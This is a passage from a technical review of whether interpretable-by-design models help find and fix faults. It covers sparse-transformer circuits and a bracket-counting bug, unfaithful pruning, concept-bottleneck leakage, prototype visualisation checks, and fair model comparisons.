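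This procedure produced the 16-fold average difference in circuit size between sparse and dense models across the 20 tasks. The gap was about the same at any given task loss. Gao and colleagues also did the reverse test and found that switching off only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task. The circuit for closing strings has just 12 nodes and 9 edges.

Even a very small circuit might not help with debugging. Pruning searches for the parts of a model that get a task right, but a developer fixing a bug needs to find the parts that cause it. Developers also have to choose a task to prune for, which is difficult if they haven't noticed the bug yet. Gao and colleagues hope that people will eventually trace circuits without choosing a task first. They think this might work for closing strings, but would probably be difficult for the other two circuits they studied by hand.

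### The bracket-counting fault

One of those circuits determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. A flat list needs one, and a list nested inside another needs two. Gao and colleagues found that the model does this in three steps. It first detects each opening bracket. An attention head then averages this signal over all the text so far to measure nesting depth. A later head predicts two closing brackets if the average exceeds a threshold.

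An average is a poor way to count because it also depends on the length of the text. The invented example below uses a threshold of 0.075 and measures length in tokens, which are the words, symbols and fragments that the model reads.

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model closes with | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | One | One |
| Short nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two | Two |
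| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One | Two |
| Comment with two unmatched brackets, then a short flat list | 3 | 25 | 0.12 | Two | One |

Gao and colleagues predicted two failures from the circuit and then confirmed them. Unmatched brackets in a code comment made the model close a flat list with two brackets, and a very long nested list made it predict only one bracket. The long-list failure occurred in the pruned circuit, the full model, and dense models of similar ability.

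This result suggests two uses for a sparse model. Developers who deploy it learn about a real weakness in the model and its cause. They could also look for faults in a sparse model and then test for the same faults in a dense model that they deploy instead. The second use is more practical, since sparse models need far more computing power than dense models of similar ability.

But no analyst searched the dense model for the same fault, with or without post hoc tools. Someone who tried longer and longer lists would probably have found the fault without reading any weights. The comment failure is less obvious, so the circuit may have helped more there. The time required is also hard to judge, because each circuit took a researcher-day, but Gao and colleagues had chosen circuits that looked simple.

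Knowing the cause of this fault doesn't make it easy to fix either. In the invented example, the long nested list and the short flat list have the same average, so no threshold can separate them. The model would need a different way to count, which probably means more training. An edit could also have side effects, because the six channels in the simplified bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts the simplification leaves out have another 1,217. The string-closing circuit should be easier to edit safely, because its main components have only 41 connections, 9 of which the circuit uses.

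### When a pruned circuit misleads

The long-list result is convincing because Gao and colleagues checked it on the full model. A pruned circuit can also suggest a fault that the full model doesn't have, as Drori (2026) shows in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*.

Drori trained small sparse models on simple stories and pruned them for tasks such as completing "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". In every sentence used for pruning, the two people had opposite genders. Drori points out that a circuit can therefore choose the right pronoun either by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite gender to the second. If Samuel replaces Mia, the first rule still gives "him", but the second gives "her".

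The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% on sentences with two people of the same gender, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Drori pruned the model 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 of the runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on same-gender sentences. An analyst who read one of these circuits would report a serious bug that the full model doesn't have.

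Pruning can even produce a circuit for nonsensical behaviour. Drori pruned a model to predict "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The resulting circuit had about 30 nodes and was over 95% accurate, while the ordinary pronoun task needed about 10 nodes. A developer who pruned a model to explain its mistakes might therefore get a small circuit that doesn't show how the model makes them.

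Individual nodes can be misleading too. One node's activation distinguished questions from statements in a pruned circuit but not in the full model. In another circuit, an attention head attended evenly to the whole sentence, although in the full model it focused on the person's name.

These results show that the pruning method is unreliable. Drori acknowledges that they don't show sparse training is a bad idea. Drori's models had only two layers, and pruning set switched-off nodes to zero instead of their average values. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but the circuit for the pronoun task would have needed about 100 nodes. Drori did confirm that sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker and less consistent advantage on the third. But the size comparison relies on the same kind of pruning, so researchers would need to repeat it with a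 more faithful method to know how much of the 16-fold difference remains.

### Carrying a change over to a dense model

Gao and colleagues also tried to link a sparse model to a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate between the two models' activations before each attention and feed-forward layer. Each bridge has an encoder that maps the dense model's activations to the sparse model's, and a decoder that does the reverse.

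Besides ordinary language modelling, the training has two main goals. The bridges should predict each model's activations from the other's, and combinations of the two models should make predictions close to those of the dense model alone. For example, the dense model might run its first few layers, a bridge would translate the result, and the sparse model would finish the prediction.

To change the dense model's behaviour, the researchers chose a readable node in the sparse model and calculated how its activation would differ if the input had some other property. They then translated this difference through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations. They demonstrated this on two tasks:

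- In the first, the input was a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed a node that records the type of quotation mark so that it indicated a single one. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply.
- In the second, the input was code ending in "return True", which a new line should follow. They changed a node that responds to lines beginning with words such as "while" and "if", which end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to predict a colon, but the effect was weaker.

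Both demonstrations made a correct prediction less likely. They show that a bridge can transfer a change from the sparse model to the dense one, but not that it can correct an error. They also changed activations for particular inputs and not the dense model's weights, so they resemble concept interventions more than global edits. A fair test would compare bridges with Laguna and colleagues' method, which changes a dense network's activations using only a probe. Training a probe takes much less compute than training a second language model.

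Without a bridge, it is hard to tell whether a circuit in a sparse model has a counterpart in a dense one. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse versions of a transformer to choose the next step in short logic proofs, then compared the circuits in the dense model with those in a model with 75% of its weights at zero. The overlap between groups of connections was low and sometimes close to chance. The overlap between the ten most important attention heads looked high, but it fell sharply once Sheng and Fu broke ties between equally important heads at random.

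Despite the low overlap, the models may solve the task in the same way, because two networks can do the same calculation with different parts. But a developer who finds a fault in a sparse model shouldn't expect to find it in the same place in a dense one. It is safer to test the dense model on an input that triggers the fault in the sparse one, as Gao and colleagues did with long lists.

### Reading one weight at a time

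As of October 2026, no follow-up appears to have tested whether sparse weights help people debug a model. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a short description can predict when a single weight matters, which is a more basic question.

They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. They gave those places to a language model, which wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". To score a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't. For example, a rule scores 0.9 if restoring the weight where the rule applies reverses 90% of the increase in loss caused by removing it, and restoring it everywhere else reverses 10%. They required a score of at least 0.75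 and rejected rules that applied to more than half of the text.

The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights with a successful rule. The last column counts only weights whose rules worked reliably across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
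| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The sparse models' weights are clearly easier to describe. But the comparison doesn't use any post hoc tool on the dense models, and an analyst wouldn't normally read a dense model one weight at a time. One reason, according to a note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for interpretability research, is that helpful and harmful connections in an ordinary transformer can both be large or small, so looking at the largest ones can miss important circuits. It would be fairer to compare the sparse model's weights with the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on the dense model.

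The method would also probably have missed the bracket fault. The rules mostly checked a single token or its neighbours, and none tracked anything across a whole passage, as counting brackets requires. The sampled weights also came from the feed-forward layers, while the bracket counter works mainly through attention. Even with a correct rule, a developer would know only when a weight matters, and she would still have to work out what it does and whether it is at fault.

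### Finding sparse parts in an existing model

Developers might not need to train a sparse model at all. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each weight matrix *W* of a finished dense model as the product of two sparse matrices:

*W* ≈ *AB*

Each column of *A* and the matching row of *B* form a unit. The column determines which inputs the unit reads, and the row determines which outputs it writes to. Researchers can prune these units down to a circuit, much as Gao and colleagues pruned nodes.

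Yan and colleagues applied this to all the attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model, and compared the result with a model trained to be sparse from the start. Both had 26.77 million nonzero weights in these matrices. After fine-tuning, the decomposed model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for the sparse-trained model, and needed less than 1% as much training text. The two models' circuits were about equally good on two tasks. On the other two, removing the sparse-trained model's circuits barely reduced its performance or improved it, so those circuits can't have been essential.

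Yan and colleagues' result is weak evidence against the models in the bracket study. About 32% of the weights in their sparse-trained model were nonzero, compared with 0.1% in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. Yan and colleagues also left out the limit on activations that Gao and colleagues used.

Their study also tested editing, but on only one prompt. They edited the original dense model to make "down" more likely than "left" after "The opposite of up is". They chose one unit and changed the weights so that whatever activated it would also push the prediction towards "down". The strongest edit multiplied the odds of "down" over "left" by about 1.24. For a similar gain, the edit changed predictions on seven unrelated prompts less than LoRA did.

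However, an edit that used the model's own activation on the prompt in place of the unit's inputs worked better still. Yan and colleagues call this an "oracle", but a developer who has the prompt can get the activation by running the model once. In this test, she could therefore have made a more precise edit without finding an interpretable unit. Editing with the unit might still work better on reworded versions of the prompt, where a useful edit should also change the model's output.

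*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) takes a related approach. Its method, VPD, splits the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model into simple components, only some of which matter for any given input. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* describes an edit from that work. The researchers found a component that responds to the first characters of emoticons and rewrote its output to favour the letter "o". The model then predicted a surprised face for every emoticon. This shows that a component can be a useful place to make an edit, but the demonstration did not compare the edit with LoRA or a locate-and-edit method.

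VPD also includes a stricter check than ordinary pruning. An optimiser searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant components whose removal most changes the model's predictions. On a scale where zero means identical predictions, the change was 0.83 after about 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. Components that look irrelevant to a behaviour can therefore still affect it, which makes it harder to know whether editing one of them is safe.

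Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decomposed individual matrices in larger models, including one with eight billion parameters. They linked each component to a feature of the model's activations, which shows a developer what information the component reads or writes. On a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, a language model judge could pick out an example that didn't belong to a component 62% of the time, compared with 20% for VPD, which is no better than guessing. They also tested whether edits to single components stay local. The main methods they compared all decompose a dense model, so the results can't show whether training a sparse model from the start would make those edits easier.

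## Which faults survive or hide inside interpretable-by-design models?

Gao and colleagues found the bracket-counting fault because it lay in a part of the model they could read. Most interpretable-by-design models also have parts that nobody can read, such as the network that computes the concept scores. The concept list can still look sensible when one of these parts has a fault. The display can also be wrong, so that a prototype appears to show something the model doesn't use.

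### Leakage: scores that carry more than their names

Most concept bottlenecks pass on soft scores, such as 0.9 for "fur", instead of a yes or no. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes a model that must tell cats from dogs using only "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true concepts can't separate them. But the model can learn to score fur slightly higher than tail for cats, and the reverse for dogs. The numbers below are invented.

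| Photograph | "Fur" | "Tail" | 100 × (fur − tail) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.95 | 0.90 | 5 | Cat |
| Dog | 0.90 | 0.95 | −5 | Dog |
| Same dog, user sets "fur" to 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 5 | Cat |
| Same dog, user sets both to 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | Undecided |

This model has perfect concept accuracy because both concepts are present and every score is above 0.5. A user who reads the weights would wrongly conclude that fur is evidence for cats and tails are evidence for dogs. If she confirms that the dog has fur, the model classifies it as a cat.

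Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a formal definition. A concept leaks information about the task when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where Ĉ is the model's representation of the concept, C its true value and Y the label. I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If cats and dogs are equally common, the true value of "fur" reveals 0 bits about the label in this example, and the score reveals 1 bit.

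Leakage can happen even when the concept scores come from a network that has never seen the final task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network to score "is a 4" and "is a 5". A second network then had to tell from these two scores whether each digit was odd or even. Both concepts were false for every image, so the second network's accuracy should have been no better than 50%, but it was 69%. Each score depends on how far the image lies from the concept's boundary, so a 9 might score a little higher on "is a 4" than a 1 does, and the second network can use that difference.

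Joint training makes the problem worse. In another experiment, the label depended on whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, and the bottleneck had concepts only for the first two. A network given the true values of those two concepts reached an AUROC of 0.875, because it had to guess when exactly one of the two numbers was positive. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999, so its two scores must have carried information about the third number.

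Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues found the same effect on the knee X-rays in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021). They trained bottlenecks with only one of the ten concepts and compared them with a model given that concept's true value. Depending on the concept, the model given the true value had a root mean square error between 0.59 and 0.80, while the joint bottlenecks had errors between 0.44 and 0.50. With all ten concepts, the joint bottleneck's error was 0.42, hardly better than with the best single concept. A developer who deletes several suspicious concepts and retrains such a model could therefore see almost no change in its performance, because the remaining scores can carry the same information.

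Havasi and colleagues' results on the CUB bird dataset show that concept accuracy doesn't reliably reveal leakage. They count a photograph as correct only if the model gets all 112 concepts right. In the joint models, λ is the weight on predicting concepts relative to predicting the species.

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft scores, sequential training | 46.1% | 73.9% |
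| Soft scores, joint training, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft scores, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Yes-or-no concepts | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Yes-or-no concepts, predicted one after another | 81.4% | 81.7% |

A model with 97% accuracy on each concept would get all 112 right only about 3% of the time if its errors were independent, so the 0.1% is less alarming than it looks. The first two rows are more worrying because the joint model is almost nine percentage points better at naming the species, and the two models' similar concept accuracy doesn't explain the gap.

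### Removing leakage or making it harmless

The last row of the table shows Havasi and colleagues' main remedy. Yes-or-no concepts have no decimals that could hide a code, but a model that predicts each concept separately can't represent the fact that fur makes scales unlikely. Their model therefore predicts concepts in sequence, using earlier answers to predict later ones. Its accuracy rose as the researchers corrected more concepts, while the accuracy of the sequential and joint soft models fell. Training it on the bird data takes roughly five times as long.

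If important concepts are missing from the list, yes-or-no concepts alone aren't enough. Havasi and colleagues add a side channel, a set of extra yes-or-no variables without names, which the user can switch off. They also estimate how complete the named concepts are:

completeness = I(*y*; *c*) / I(*y*; *c*, *x*)

If the concepts *c* carry 3 bits of information about the label *y*, and the concepts and the image *x* together carry 4, completeness is 0.75. A low value is a sign that much of the prediction depends on something the named concepts don't cover. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest an easier check: comparing the accuracy of soft and yes-or-no concept scores. If the soft scores do much better, the concept list probably needs work. They also warn that yes-or-no concepts can leak, since even a modest number of meaningless ones can capture more information about the images than expected.

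Another approach penalises each concept score for holding more information than is needed to represent its concept. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose such a penalty because training a score to predict a concept doesn't stop the score from encoding other information. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses similar penalties and reports that accuracy rises steadily as simulated users correct more groups of concepts.

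Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. On a version of the bird task with only 22 concepts, a bottleneck with little leakage identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid with 500 extra unnamed activations identified 73.3%, predicted the concepts about as well and gained more from corrections. The hybrid needed an extra training loss, which measures the model's error after every concept is set to its true value.

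The paper also compares the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as in two copies of the low-leakage model trained from different random starts. This is good evidence that the hybrid uses its named concepts sensibly, but it reveals little about the other 500 activations, whose small weights can add up. Those activations probably account for most of the 26-point gain in accuracy. If some of them respond to the background, the concept list won't show it. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern but sets them aside as a problem of neural networks in general. They are still the main concern for someone choosing a model because it should be easier to debug.

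### Concept detectors that rely on the wrong cue

A bottleneck can rely on a spurious correlation without any leakage or extra activations. Suppose every waterbird has webbed feet and no landbird does. A detector for "webbed feet" that responds only to water would be right on 95% of the Waterbirds training images. The typical explanation, that the bird is a waterbird because it has webbed feet, would sound correct.

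Repairs that work on the concept list do not fix this fault. The developer has no reason to delete "webbed feet", CBDebug needs a rejected concept to start, and a concept intervention would correct only one photograph.

Koh and colleagues' experiment with shuffled backgrounds suggests that this happens in practice. Their bottlenecks got almost half of the test images wrong, compared with about a fifth of ordinary bird photographs. In a strict bottleneck, the background can affect the prediction only through the concept scores, so if the change of background caused the errors, it must have distorted those scores. Some of the extra errors could have occurred because the artificial images were harder to classify.

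Margeloiu and colleagues applied saliency maps to the detectors. The maps highlighted the whole bird for "wing pattern" and missed the leg for "leg color", whether or not the two stages were trained jointly. The researchers caution that existing saliency methods may not suit concept bottlenecks, so the maps are weak evidence on their own. But the training labels offer a plausible explanation. All birds of a species had the same concept labels, so a detector that recognises the species from the bird's head can get the leg colour right without using the leg.

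The best check is to measure concept accuracy on images where the concept appears without the suspected cue, or the cue without the concept. In the invented example, the detector would miss every webbed-footed bird photographed on land. This is worst-group accuracy applied to a concept instead of the final label. Both versions require someone to suspect the cue and find suitable images. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) makes the related criticism that concept bottlenecks leave spurious correlations in the concept layer unaddressed.

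### Right answers from concepts with the wrong meaning

In a reasoning shortcut, a model's final answers are correct but its concepts have the wrong meanings. Suppose a model predicts whether two shapes in a picture have the same colour, and every shape is red or blue. It uses one detector to label each shape's colour, then compares the labels. If the detector labels every red shape blue and every blue shape red, the final answers are all still correct.

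More colours allow more shortcuts. With four colours, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the names, all of which give perfect answers, but only one has the right meanings. If green and yellow never appear in the same training picture, the detector can also give them the same name without causing any wrong answers in training. The fault then appears only when someone shows the model a green shape beside a yellow one.

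Correcting a label can also make a right answer wrong. Given two red shapes, the model with reversed colours labels both blue and correctly answers "same". If a user changes the left label to red, the model compares red with blue and answers "different". The user has to correct both labels to restore the right answer. A developer who reuses the detector for another task, such as finding red shapes, will get the wrong shapes every time.

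A few labelled shapes of each colour would expose the reversal. An ordinary concept bottleneck has concept labels for all its training data, so it is much less prone to this fault than a model that learns its concepts from the final labels. The risk is higher when another model supplies the concept labels, as CLIP and GPT-3 did in some of Laguna and colleagues' experiments. If those labels have the wrong meaning, accuracy measured against them will not reveal the error.

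Training with corrections may also help give neurons their intended meanings. Espinosa Zarlenga chose 22 neurons in an ordinary network and trained it to predict the right species after overwriting those neurons with true concept values. The network was not separately trained to predict the concepts, but each neuron came to track its concept, with an average AUROC of 0.81. Training bottlenecks directly on concept labels still worked better, with a score of about 0.94.

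### More concepts than anyone will check

Designers can add missing concepts to the list, but people have limited time to check it. At three seconds per concept, checking all 112 bird attributes would take more than five minutes per photograph. A short list is easier to check but leaves out more of what the model needs, so the designer has to accept either lower accuracy or more leakage.

Users will usually correct only a few concepts in a long list. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can be a problem. Suppose a hybrid model adds a concept score to an unnamed activation, and the correct output is 1. The concept is present, but the model scores it 0. During training, the model has learned to compensate for this mistake by setting the unnamed activation to 1, so the output is correct. When a user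 changes the concept score to 1, the unnamed activation stays at 1 and the output rises to 2.

The researchers trained hybrid models on each of 80 sets of 50 concepts from the bird dataset. Fifty concepts give 2⁵⁰ possible combinations of corrections, so they sampled 512 orders in which a user might correct the concepts. With the loss that Espinosa Zarlenga recommends, correcting every concept brought the average error slightly below its starting point, as intended. But in 91.2% of the sampled orders, the average error rose above its starting point at some stage along the way.

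They reduced this with a second training loss:

max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it)

The penalty is zero when the extra correction helps or makes no difference. Adding the penalty reduced the share of orders with a harmful stage to 51.4% and barely changed species accuracy.

The increases in loss behind the 91.2% were small on average. At its worst point, the average order raised the loss by 0.0054, and the new penalty cut this to 0.0004. These figures are averages over many images, so corrections to an individual photograph could do much more harm or good. The sampled orders were random, while a person would probably start with the concepts that look wrong. The finding is still a good reason to test a model after one, two or five corrections, not just after all 50, because most users will never make that many.

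### Prototypes that appear to show the wrong thing

Prototype networks don't need a list of named concepts, but users have to trust the picture that stands for each prototype. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree draw these pictures by enlarging a coarse grid of similarity scores to the size of the photograph. This assumes that each cell depends only on the patch beneath it, but in a deep network a cell can depend on a much larger area, perhaps the whole photograph.

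*Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) tested the pictures that show which part of an image matches a prototype. The test blacked out up to 2% of each image, starting with the pixels marked as most important. If the picture is right, the similarity score should fall sharply. For ProtoTree's prototypes, an average of 98% of the score remained, compared with 99% when the pixels were chosen at random. A more careful method called PRP, which traces the score back through the network's layers, left 78%.

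They then used outlines of the birds to count the prototypes that seemed to show almost only background. SmoothGrads, the other alternative in the table, averages a pixel's influence over several noisy copies of the image.

| Model | Standard picture | SmoothGrads | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 35.4% | 8.7% | 0.5% |
| ProtoPNet with a VGG19 network | 15.4% | 11.3% | 10.0% |
| ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50 network | 2.1% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

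A developer looking at ProtoTree's standard pictures would think that a third of its prototypes were biased towards the background. Most of that apparent bias seems to come from the method used to draw the pictures. If she deleted those prototypes, she could remove useful information about birds and make the model worse. The ProtoPNet results change less, probably because the researchers had cropped its photographs to the bird, which left less background to highlight by mistake.

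ProtoTree may still use the background despite PRP's 0.5% figure, which covers only the 2% of pixels with the most influence. Removing those pixels left most of the similarity score intact, so the background could contribute through the others. An inaccurate picture can hide a real bias as easily as it can suggest a false one, which was also Davoodi and colleagues' concern about ProtoPNet's rectangles.

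Even a picture of the right region doesn't show which feature the network matched. It could have matched two patches of red wing by their colour, their texture or some pattern that people wouldn't notice. Xu-Darme and colleagues point out that two patches can be close in the network's internal representation without looking alike to a person. In line with this, Davoodi and colleagues found that people saw a resemblance in only about 40% of ProtoPNet's matches.

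One remedy is to change the colour or shape of things in the image and record how much each prototype's similarity score falls. If the score falls sharply when the colour changes, colour matters to that prototype. This test doesn't need a picture of the prototype's location, so it also avoids the problem of drawing one. Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that prototype networks of this kind are not yet inherently self-explainable, and recommend judging them on the quality of their explanations instead of their accuracy.

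### Deliberate manipulation

All these faults can arise by accident, but someone could also exploit them. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists fragility to perturbations among the five most important limitations of models that learn from labelled concepts. If small changes to an image can alter the concept scores, an attacker may be able to change what a user sees or what the model predicts.

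An inspector therefore shouldn't accept a clean concept list or a set of plausible prototypes as proof that a supplier's model is sound. She needs access to the whole model, including any unnamed activations, and should test it on images the supplier hasn't seen. Checks for accidental faults are useful too, but a model altered to pass a known check could still fail a new one, which is a reason to keep some test images secret.

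### Are these faults worse than those of post hoc tools?

Post hoc tools also miss faults. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, none of them helped people detect a planted shortcut that they had not been warned about. A concept bottleneck has a similar limitation, since its list of concepts can't include a background cue that nobody thought to name.

Păduraru and colleagues show that post hoc tools don't always need a user who suspects the fault. Their method, BEE, starts with CLIP, which represents images and phrases in the same space. It trains a linear classifier on CLIP's image representations, with each class's weights starting at the representation of the class name. During training, the weights drift towards whatever else predicts the class. BEE collects phrases from automatic captions of the training images, removes those that describe a class and scores the rest:

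score = similarity to this class's weights − lowest similarity to any class's weights

If "firemen" has a similarity of 0.30 to the weights for "fire truck" and 0.05 to those of the least similar class, its score is 0.25. BEE reports the phrases with the highest scores as likely spurious cues. It doesn't need images that the model misclassifies.

The researchers tested some of these cues on a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet, using 1,000 generated images for each description. When the description was a simple one of a peafowl, the model classified every image correctly. When the description added firemen, it classified 5.3% of the images as peafowl and 93.4% as fire trucks. The new descriptions also changed the rest of the scene, so the firemen may not account for the whole drop, but BEE had predicted that the model would mistake the peafowl for a fire truck.

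BEE still can't find a cue that the captions leave out, and it needs a model that represents images and words together. Păduraru and colleagues tested whether the cues affect models, but not whether developers find more faults with the tool. Even so, BEE weakens the argument for choosing a bottleneck because post hoc methods can't find unsuspected cues. Developers could in principle use BEE to inspect bottlenecks too. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' post hoc bottleneck built on CLIP represents each concept as a linear direction in a space shared by images and words, so a developer could check whether "webbed feet" lies suspiciously close to "water".

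Dense networks can also use the background, mix concepts together and encode information that people can't see, so hidden information alone doesn't make an interpretable-by-design model worse than a dense one. Koh and colleagues' bottlenecks also made fewer errors than the standard network when the backgrounds changed, although both did badly. Named parts make some tests easier, because a developer can compare each part's score with labelled images. A dense network has no named parts, so it has no such scores until someone adds a probe.

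Concept names can make a developer stop investigating too early. "Webbed feet, so waterbird" may satisfy her, when an unexplained prediction from a dense network would have told her to look further. To investigate further, she needs the same post hoc tools that she would use on a dense network. Margeloiu and colleagues examined concept detectors with saliency maps, and Xu-Darme and colleagues needed PRP to find out that ProtoTree's pictures were misleading. A fair comparison should therefore let people use post hoc tools on both models. It should also include faults planted inside a concept detector, because planting them only in the concept list will favour the bottleneck model.

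## How much of a measured advantage comes from capability, labels or effort?

Even if both models start with the same planted fault, one can do better for reasons unrelated to how interpretable it is. It may be more capable, its developers may have had more labelled data, or they may have spent longer tuning it.

### Gain and final level

A gap in capability can bias a comparison in either direction. A weaker model makes more mistakes, many of them simple, so an analyst has more to find and an edit can help more. But it may lack the knowledge an edit depends on, or may never have learned the fault being studied. Hewitt and colleagues found that Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters did very well on the stereotype and gender bias tests before any editing, and concluded that these models hadn't yet learned the biases. A small transparent model could look unbiased for the same reason.

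The table shows their results for the Backpack and GPT-J, converted to success rates before and after editing. It uses the middle cap, which lets general loss rise by at most 0.01%. The last column is for GPT-J with the edited Backpack's changes added to its predictions.

| Task | Backpack, before | Backpack, after sense finetuning | GPT-J, before | GPT-J, after LoRA | GPT-J with the Backpack's edits |
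|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 9.9% | 14.2% | 42.8% | 53.9% | 49.2% |
| Company heads | 3.1% | 3.7% | 13.6% | 30.2% | 14.6% |
| Stereotypes | 76.3% | 80.1% | 68.9% | 69.4% | 72.9% |
| Gender bias | 9.2% | 20.9% | 13.6% | 15.9% | 18.6% |
| Recent topics | 23.0% | 23.6% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 47.2% |
| Hard syntax | 56.4% | 71.5% | 54.5% | 60.7% | 72.6% |

The test sets appear to be the same for both models. Hewitt and colleagues list one test set per task, with 583 examples for capitals and 360 for syntax, and the models split text into the same tokens. The cap is relative to each model's own loss, so it was probably slightly lower for GPT-J in absolute terms.

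On capitals, the edited Backpack still succeeds only a third as often as unedited GPT-J, so GPT-J is the better choice for someone who needs correct capitals, however easy the Backpack is to edit. On syntax, the two models score within two points of each other before editing, and the Backpack is almost 11 points ahead after it. The initial difference can't explain much of that lead.

But the Backpack's lead on syntax depends on how much general loss is allowed to rise. When Hewitt and colleagues allowed a 0.1% rise, LoRA brought GPT-J to 86.2%, while the Backpack reached 72.8%. LoRA did no measurable damage on the sentences that tested whether the edit had spread too far. A developer who can accept that rise would do better with GPT-J on syntax too.

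The final level matters most to someone choosing a model to use. The gain is more useful to a researcher studying whether an architecture makes editing easier, but it also depends on where the model starts. Suppose one model gives the right capital a probability of 12% and another gives it 1%. Doubling the first probability takes it past the 20% needed for success. Multiplying the second by ten takes it only to 10%, so that edit counts as a failure despite the larger relative increase.

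Dividing each gain by the failure rate before editing adjusts for how much room each model had to improve. On capitals, sense finetuning fixed about 5% of the Backpack's failures, and LoRA fixed 19% of GPT-J's. On syntax, sense finetuning fixed 35% and LoRA fixed 14%. The threshold problem remains because this adjustment ignores how close each failure was to succeeding.

The last two columns are a better check because both methods start from the same GPT-J. LoRA still does better on capitals and company heads, and the Backpack's edits do better on syntax and both kinds of bias. The Backpack's strengths under this cap therefore don't come only from an easier starting point.

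### Four ways to match two models

Researchers can match models on loss, accuracy, training compute or number of parameters, and the choice can decide which model wins.

Gao and colleagues found 16-fold smaller circuits in sparse transformers than in dense ones matched for pretraining loss. Matching on loss suits the question of whether sparse weights make the same level of ability easier to read. The models also seem to match on more than average loss. Tokens that were hard for the sparse models to predict were also hard for the dense ones, about as consistently as between two dense models trained from different random starts.

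Still, a sparse model can reach a given loss in more than one way. Gao and colleagues found that training a sparse model on more text lowered its loss but generally made its circuits larger. Making the model wider without adding nonzero weights lowered the loss and made the circuits smaller. Two teams could therefore match the same dense model's loss and report different circuit sizes.

Classifiers matched on accuracy, the natural measure to use, can still make different kinds of error. Two bird classifiers might each get 90% of photographs right, with one failing on birds against unusual backgrounds for their species and the other on blurred photographs. Only the first has the fault analysts are looking for. A concept bottleneck can also reach the target accuracy through leakage, which makes it harder to interpret.

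Matching models by parameter count is especially awkward when one is sparse. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, a model with a billion weights uses only a million of them. A dense model with a billion weights would be far more capable, and one with a million might be too weak.

The comparison changes most when both models are given equal compute. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than dense models of comparable capability. With the compute used for the sparse model, a developer could train a much better dense one. The numbers in this example are invented.

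| Matched on | Model | Faults at the start | Faults repaired | Faults left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Sparse | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Loss | Dense | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Training compute | Sparse | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Training compute | Larger dense | 50 | 8 | 42 |

The sparse model is easier to repair than the dense one, whether the two are matched on loss or on compute. At equal loss, it also ends up with fewer faults, but at equal compute the dense model ends up with fewer because it had fewer to begin with. If a dense model costs $1,000 a month to run, a sparse one of similar ability would cost $100,000 to $1 million.

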